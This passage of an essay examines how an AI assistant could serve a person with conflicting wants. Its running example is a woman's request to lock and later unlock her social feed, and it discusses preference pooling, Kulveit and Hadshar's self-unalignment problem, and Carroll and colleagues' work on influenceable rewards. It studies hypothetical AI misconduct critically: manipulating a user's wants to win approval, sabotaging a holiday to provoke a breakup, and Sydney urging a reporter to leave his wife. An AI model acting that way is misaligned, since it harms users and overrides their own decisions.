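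Half the time the two diners have mushroom and someone offers them anchovy. The other half, they have anchovy and someone offers them pepperoni. One diner or the other vetoes each swap, so they eat mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time. That is worth 2 on average to the diner who likes anchovies and 1.5 to the other diner. If both give up their vetoes, they eat anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, which is worth 2.5 and 2 respectively. Both do better because they eat anchovy as often as before, and both prefer pepperoni to the mushroom it replaces.

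The deal needs adjusting if one topping is offered more often than the other. If pepperoni is offered twice as often as anchovy, for example, the diner who likes anchovies gains nothing by giving up his veto completely. But if he tosses a coin each time to decide whether to use the veto, both diners gain a third of a unit on average. With the right deals, the committee chooses as if it had a single utility function.

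This requires the members to agree about which offers are likely, and somebody has to enforce the deal. An undivided person whose preferences have gaps also has less reason to make one. She can avoid ending up with something worse than an option she turned down just by remembering what she turned down. Two parts of a person would have more to gain from a deal, but it is unclear what would make them keep it. The woman's assistant could enforce the deal if she asked.

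### Weighted sums and fair procedures

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under fairly mild assumptions, a group with a single utility function must be maximising a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Maximising such a sum can be bad for some members. Suppose two members share ten slices of cake, and each values every slice at 1. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, giving everything to the member with the larger weight scores 6 and an even split scores 5, so the other member gets nothing. With equal weights, every division scores 5, so the group has no reason to prefer an even split to giving one member the whole cake, and the slightest inducement would be enough to make it choose either.

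The members could toss a coin for the cake, but the loser would have no reason to respect the result. Members could also cheat before the calculation by exaggerating how much they like cake, since each would get more and nobody can check. It is safer to use a procedure in which nobody gains by cheating, such as having one member cut the cake and the other choose a piece. For decisions that don't involve dividing anything, members could vote, take charge of different kinds of decision, or let chance pick who decides.

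The woman with the feed could use a version of cut-and-choose. At nine on Sunday she divides the coming week's evenings into two groups, and at 11.30 she picks the group in which the feed will stay open. If she divided them six to one, she would probably pick the six at 11.30, so at nine she has reason to divide them as evenly as she can.

The case against weighted sums is weaker when each extra unit of something gives less pleasure than the one before. The planner in Thaler's cashew example maximised a simple sum and still put out two handfuls each evening. A weighted sum does worst when the gains to one part of the person never shrink, as when someone always wants ten more minutes of scrolling.

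### When joining a group benefits every member

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, worked out when parts can combine without any of them being made worse off. They wrote about neural networks, but the mathematics is general. They treat a goal as a kind of expectation, as in predictive processing, so they represent each part i by the probabilities Pᵢ(o) it gives to the possible outcomes o. The more a part favours an outcome, the higher the probability.

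A group can pool these probabilities in two standard ways. A linear pool takes their weighted average, which amounts to picking one member at random and letting it decide. A logarithmic pool raises each member's probability to the power of its weight, multiplies the results, and rescales them to add up to 1. If any member considers an outcome almost impossible, the group gives it a very low probability, so each member almost has a veto.

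Member i benefits from joining if its average value of log Pᵢ(o) is higher when outcomes follow the group's probabilities P than when they follow its own probabilities Pᵢ. Lee and colleagues proved that a linear pool can never benefit some members without harming others, and neither can a logarithmic pool of two members when there are only two outcomes. With three or more outcomes, a logarithmic pool can benefit every member.

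Suppose one member gives a locked feed a probability of 0.8 and an open feed 0.2, and the other member gives them 0.2 and 0.8. With equal weights, both kinds of pool give each outcome 0.5. Each member's average then falls by 0.42, from −0.50 to −0.92.

Now suppose that both members mostly want to read in bed, but one sometimes wants to ring a friend and the other sometimes wants to scroll:

| | Read | Ring a friend | Scroll | Gain for each member |
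|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member who likes ringing | 0.899 | 0.100 | 0.001 | |
| Member who likes scrolling | 0.899 | 0.001 | 0.100 | |
| Linear pool | 0.899 | 0.051 | 0.051 | −0.23 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.978 | 0.011 | 0.011 | +0.13 |

The logarithmic pool benefits both members because it almost eliminates the two outcomes they disagree about and leaves the one they share.

It is doubtful whether this is a benefit in the ordinary sense. By this measure, a member does best when the group always picks that member's favourite outcome. If the member who likes ringing really wants to ring a friend one night in ten, the pool has removed nine of every ten calls, and the result counts as an improvement. Still, the example suggests that an assistant offering only a locked or an open feed leaves the woman's wants in direct conflict, while a third option, such as letting through messages from friends,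 may suit them all.

Lee and colleagues also proved that anyone can split a set of probabilities with no zeros into any number of different members whose probabilities pool to the original set. An AI that had learned exactly how likely the woman was to do each thing could therefore describe her as made up of two members or two hundred, and both descriptions would fit her behaviour equally well.

### The self-unalignment problem

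People often define an aligned AI as one that does what a person wants. In *The self-unalignment problem*, Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar (2023) point out that by most versions of this definition, it is unclear whether people are aligned with themselves. Their toy model of a person consists of parts that want different things, a shared model of the world, and an aggregation rule that turns the parts' wants into actions. An AI could serve the parts, the rule's output, or the whole system.

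An assistant that serves the output does whatever the woman last asked, so it locks the feed at nine and unlocks it at 11.30. This neglects any part of her that regularly loses, such as a wish to sleep that never wins after eleven. A clever assistant might also discover that it can gain approval by changing the parts. Kulveit and Hadshar imagine a man who asks an AI to make him more productive. The AI works out that he would get more done if he stopped caring about his friends, family and hobbies. Similarly, the woman's assistant could end her late-night requests by turning her against the friends whose posts she wants to read.

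An assistant that serves the parts learns what each of them wants and finds a better compromise than she would, but it may override her own way of deciding. In another of their examples, a woman asks an AI to choose a holiday for her and her partner. The AI simulates years of her thoughts and concludes that she would rather leave him, so it books somewhere horrible to start a quarrel. If the woman with the feed asked for a lock, a similar assistant might decide that her parts wanted company and invite her sister to move in. It might be right about what they wanted, but it would still be overriding her decision to use a lock.

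Serving the whole system would mean training a large model on everything the woman does and says, so that it learned her parts along with her beliefs and her way of settling conflicts. Designers would probably then let the model think for longer than she can. Nobody knows whether the extra thinking would preserve the balance among her parts. A wish to see new posts is easy to represent, while a wish to be a good friend depends on much more of her life. Extra computing power might strengthen one far more than the other, in which case the model's answer would depend more on the training method than on her.

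Whether an AI's behaviour seems aligned can depend on which of a person's wishes it is meant to serve. In 2023, Microsoft's chatbot Sydney told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Most people considered it badly misaligned, since the reporter presumably wanted to stay married. But he also wanted a shocking, memorable story, and he got one. Kulveit and Hadshar argue that unless designers say how an AI should handle a person's inner conflicts, they can describe almost any behaviour as serving somebody's wishes. They do not claim that Sydney understood that the reporter wanted such a story.

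### Extrapolation, bargaining and bets

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition in 2004. An AI following it would do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, to the extent that their wishes then agreed. This resembles the philosophers' test of informed preferences, applied to humanity as a whole. Kulveit and Hadshar think it addresses the right problem but is far from anything an engineer could train a system to do. As with that test, reflection might not lead to a single verdict for the woman with the feed. Adding her wishes about her own wants may not settle it either, because several combinations of wants and wishes about wants could be stable.

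The parts of a person could negotiate, and the AI would carry out a deal that no part could improve on without making another worse off. This avoids the need for an ideal version of the person. But the parts may disagree about facts as well as goals. Andrew Critch proved that when the parties have different beliefs, such a deal must over time give more influence to whoever predicts best.

Suppose one part of the woman thinks there is an 80% chance that she will put the phone down within ten minutes of opening the feed, and another part thinks there is a 20% chance. Each expects to be right, so both welcome a deal that rewards accuracy with influence. They start with equal weights. After each night, the deal multiplies each part's weight by the probability that part gave to what happened. If she scrolls for longer than ten minutes on each of the first three nights, the optimistic part's share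 of the influence falls from 50% to 1.5%.

Kulveit and Hadshar call this result "somewhat cruel". The optimistic part was wrong about her self-control, but that doesn't make her wish to hear from friends less important. They add that parts with simple wants could devote more of their limited capacity to prediction, and so would tend to win. However, the theorem has this effect only if the parts disagree about facts, and in Kulveit and Hadshar's toy model the parts share one model of the world. The woman remembers at 11.30 everything she knew at nine, so her case is closer to the toy model than to a bet between strangers. Critch's result would be more likely to apply to Sotala's learned reactions, which have no access to each other.

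### When the AI can change what a person wants

All these proposals become harder to apply if the AI affects the wants it is supposed to serve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that and order fast food. If its developers had trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it might have learned that calming her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. She would end up content, but the Alice who made the first request would be horrified.

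In one model, a person's state of mind determines how they value each of the AI's actions, and those actions can change that state of mind. Bob, for example, doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. He would value seeing the first one at −100, but it would turn him into someone who values seeing each one at 100. If doing nothing counts as 0, an AI that adds up the values he assigns at each step gets −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 over three steps, so it makes him a conspiracy theorist. An AI that judges everything by his final opinion would show him a conspiracy theory even if it had only one step.

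Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible goals for such an AI:

| Goal | Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | The AI gains by making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | It can lock in early views or lead to a life she later hates |
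| Natural shifts | The person she would have become without the AI | It gives up on helping her improve on that, and can still influence her badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if the AI leaves her development unchanged | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | The present person, one step ahead | Clickbait still pays |
| Privileged reward | One chosen version of her, such as an ideal one | Somebody has to choose it |
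| Unambiguous improvement | Every version she could become | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |

An AI that serves a person's initial self can still have a reason to change that person. In an example adapted from Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he became one. An AI that serves his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

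The last goal in the table is the paper's own proposal. The AI may act only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as if the AI had done nothing. It then picks a plan that no other permitted plan improves on. In Bob's case, the only permitted plan is to do nothing. Like the earlier rule that every self must accept a change, the proposal rules out locking the woman's feed for tonight alone.

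However, doing nothing also favours one of her selves. If the assistant does nothing, the feed stays open, which is what she wants at 11.30. If her phone had come with a lock that only the assistant could open, doing nothing would favour what she wants at nine. The requirement that nobody be worse off therefore protects whichever self the starting point already suits. Carroll and colleagues accept that their proposal risks favouring inaction, and they doubt that any definition of the best outcome will work in every case. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help friends whose preferences change, even without a theory of how to do it.

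Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on this work by dividing each person's preferences into layers. Their layers are short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. They would let an AI improve a person's well-being only within certain limits, one of which they call inner coherence. At each time t the AI estimates the disagreement Dₜ between the layers. It may follow a plan only if

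D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + … ≤ ε,

where γ, which is at most 1, can reduce the weight of later conflict and ε is the most conflict allowed.

Suppose the woman's values would lead her to lock the feed 90% of the time and her short-term wants 20% of the time. Their disagreement is 0.28 by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. Over seven evenings with γ = 1, this adds up to 1.9. If her short-term wants moved to 70%, the total would fall to 0.2. With a limit of 1, a plan would fail if it left her as she is but could pass by quickly changing her wants.

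But the total would be the same if her values moved towards her wants instead. An assistant could meet the limit by persuading her that sleep is overrated. The gay man from a strict church would also become more coherent if he lost either his desire for a partner or his belief that it is sinful, and the formula does not distinguish between the two changes. The formula also counts conflict that the person had before meeting the AI.

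The other limits help with some of this. A plan must be one that the person will endorse at the end, must not change her preferences too much or too fast compared with some baseline, and must not be expected to make her factual beliefs less accurate. The more uncertain or conflicted her preferences are, the more the AI should favour keeping her options open. That makes sense when the alternatives are irreversible, but the woman at nine is asking for fewer options. Kanwal and Tran leave designers to decide how to define the layers, what baseline to use and how large the limits should be.

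### The person, the parts or no level at all

Whether an AI should serve parts at all is a separate dispute. There is an obvious case for serving the whole person, since persons sign contracts, make promises and live with the results. When the woman is tired the next morning, no part of her is rested. Korsgaard's argument that a person has only one body, and so has to settle her conflicts somehow, also supports this view. *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* considers the objection that treating people as unified agents is usually good enough, and may be good enough for aligning AI too.

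According to the essay, people are fairly consistent when they trade stocks for money, but much less so when they trade money for free time or friendship, where very different parts of the mind are involved. It suggests that utility functions may fit the parts better than the whole person. Two players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma may each have clear goals, yet the sequence of outcomes they produce need not follow any consistent ranking. If a mind works like this, an AI looking for agents with consistent preferences will find them among the mind's parts. One reader thought this would be good news, because the AI would then only need a fair way to divide things between the parts.

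However, having consistent goals is not a reason to be served, since even a thermostat has them. The parts that researchers have proposed also do poorly on the tests of a self, and an AI that looked for parts in the woman's behaviour could find any number of them. Thinking in terms of parts may still help the AI understand her, for example if loneliness is behind her wish to unlock the feed.

Kulveit and Hadshar hope for a theory of hierarchical agency, which would describe how intentions interact across scales, from parts of a mind to companies. In their example, part of Microsoft may have enjoyed the attention its chatbot Sydney attracted, part worried about bad publicity, and part cared only about shareholders. Interests at different levels can also conflict. Lee and colleagues proved that a member can benefit from joining a group while one of that member's own parts ends up worse off.

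A theory of this kind could help predict how a mind or a company will behave. But if no level had special authority, the woman's household would have as good a claim as she does. Suppose her husband wants her phone off at ten. An assistant that treated all levels alike could count his wish along with her own wish for sleep and override the part of her that wants the feed. Most people would object that it is her phone. Consent, privacy and responsibility depend on treating the person as special, and an AI that stopped doing so would need a very good replacement.

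### Asking, waiting and honouring commitments

Even if the person has the final say, the assistant has to do something at 11.30. It could ask her what she wants, but the wording of the question can favour one side. "Do you still want to get a good night's sleep?" and "Do you want to see what your friends are doing?" invite different answers. *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* warns that an AI could use carefully chosen questions to shift power between parts of a person. It also suggests that the part of us that answers questions may be unusually concerned with what society approves of. The assistant could reduce the problem by mentioning both considerations and using the same wording every time.

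If the assistant opens the feed fifteen minutes after she asks, a passing urge may fade while a settled wish survives. Favouring wants that last is often reasonable, but a friend's message that matters tonight may not matter tomorrow. Still, a delay does less harm than a refusal, and a button to skip the wait in an emergency would deal with the worst cases.

Honouring her earlier request gives more weight to the woman at nine. In *Coalitional agency*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo gives a reason to do this that doesn't depend on the earlier self being wiser. If I break the commitments my past self made, I can hardly expect my future self to keep mine. He says that he respects the wishes of his younger selves, and that this is usually easy because he now knows more and has more resources. But he acknowledges that an earlier self may have been badly mistaken, and that keeping a commitment can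 then require a great sacrifice. Going one night without a feed is a much smaller sacrifice than the one facing the middle-aged Russian whose younger self gave away his estates.

An assistant cannot handle the 11.30 request without helping one side, but it can leave most of the choice to her. On a quiet afternoon, it could show her what she asked for over the past month and let her choose a procedure, such as a lock that opens after a fifteen-minute wait. She might still demand a different procedure at 11.30. If she has agreed that changes take effect the next day, as with the waiting period for gamblers who end a ban, the assistant can accept her demand without unlocking the feed that night. Holding this conversation in the afternoon favors whatever she wants then. To offset that, the assistant could ask her one night at 11.30 whether she thinks the procedure is fair, and bring up her answer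 at their next review.
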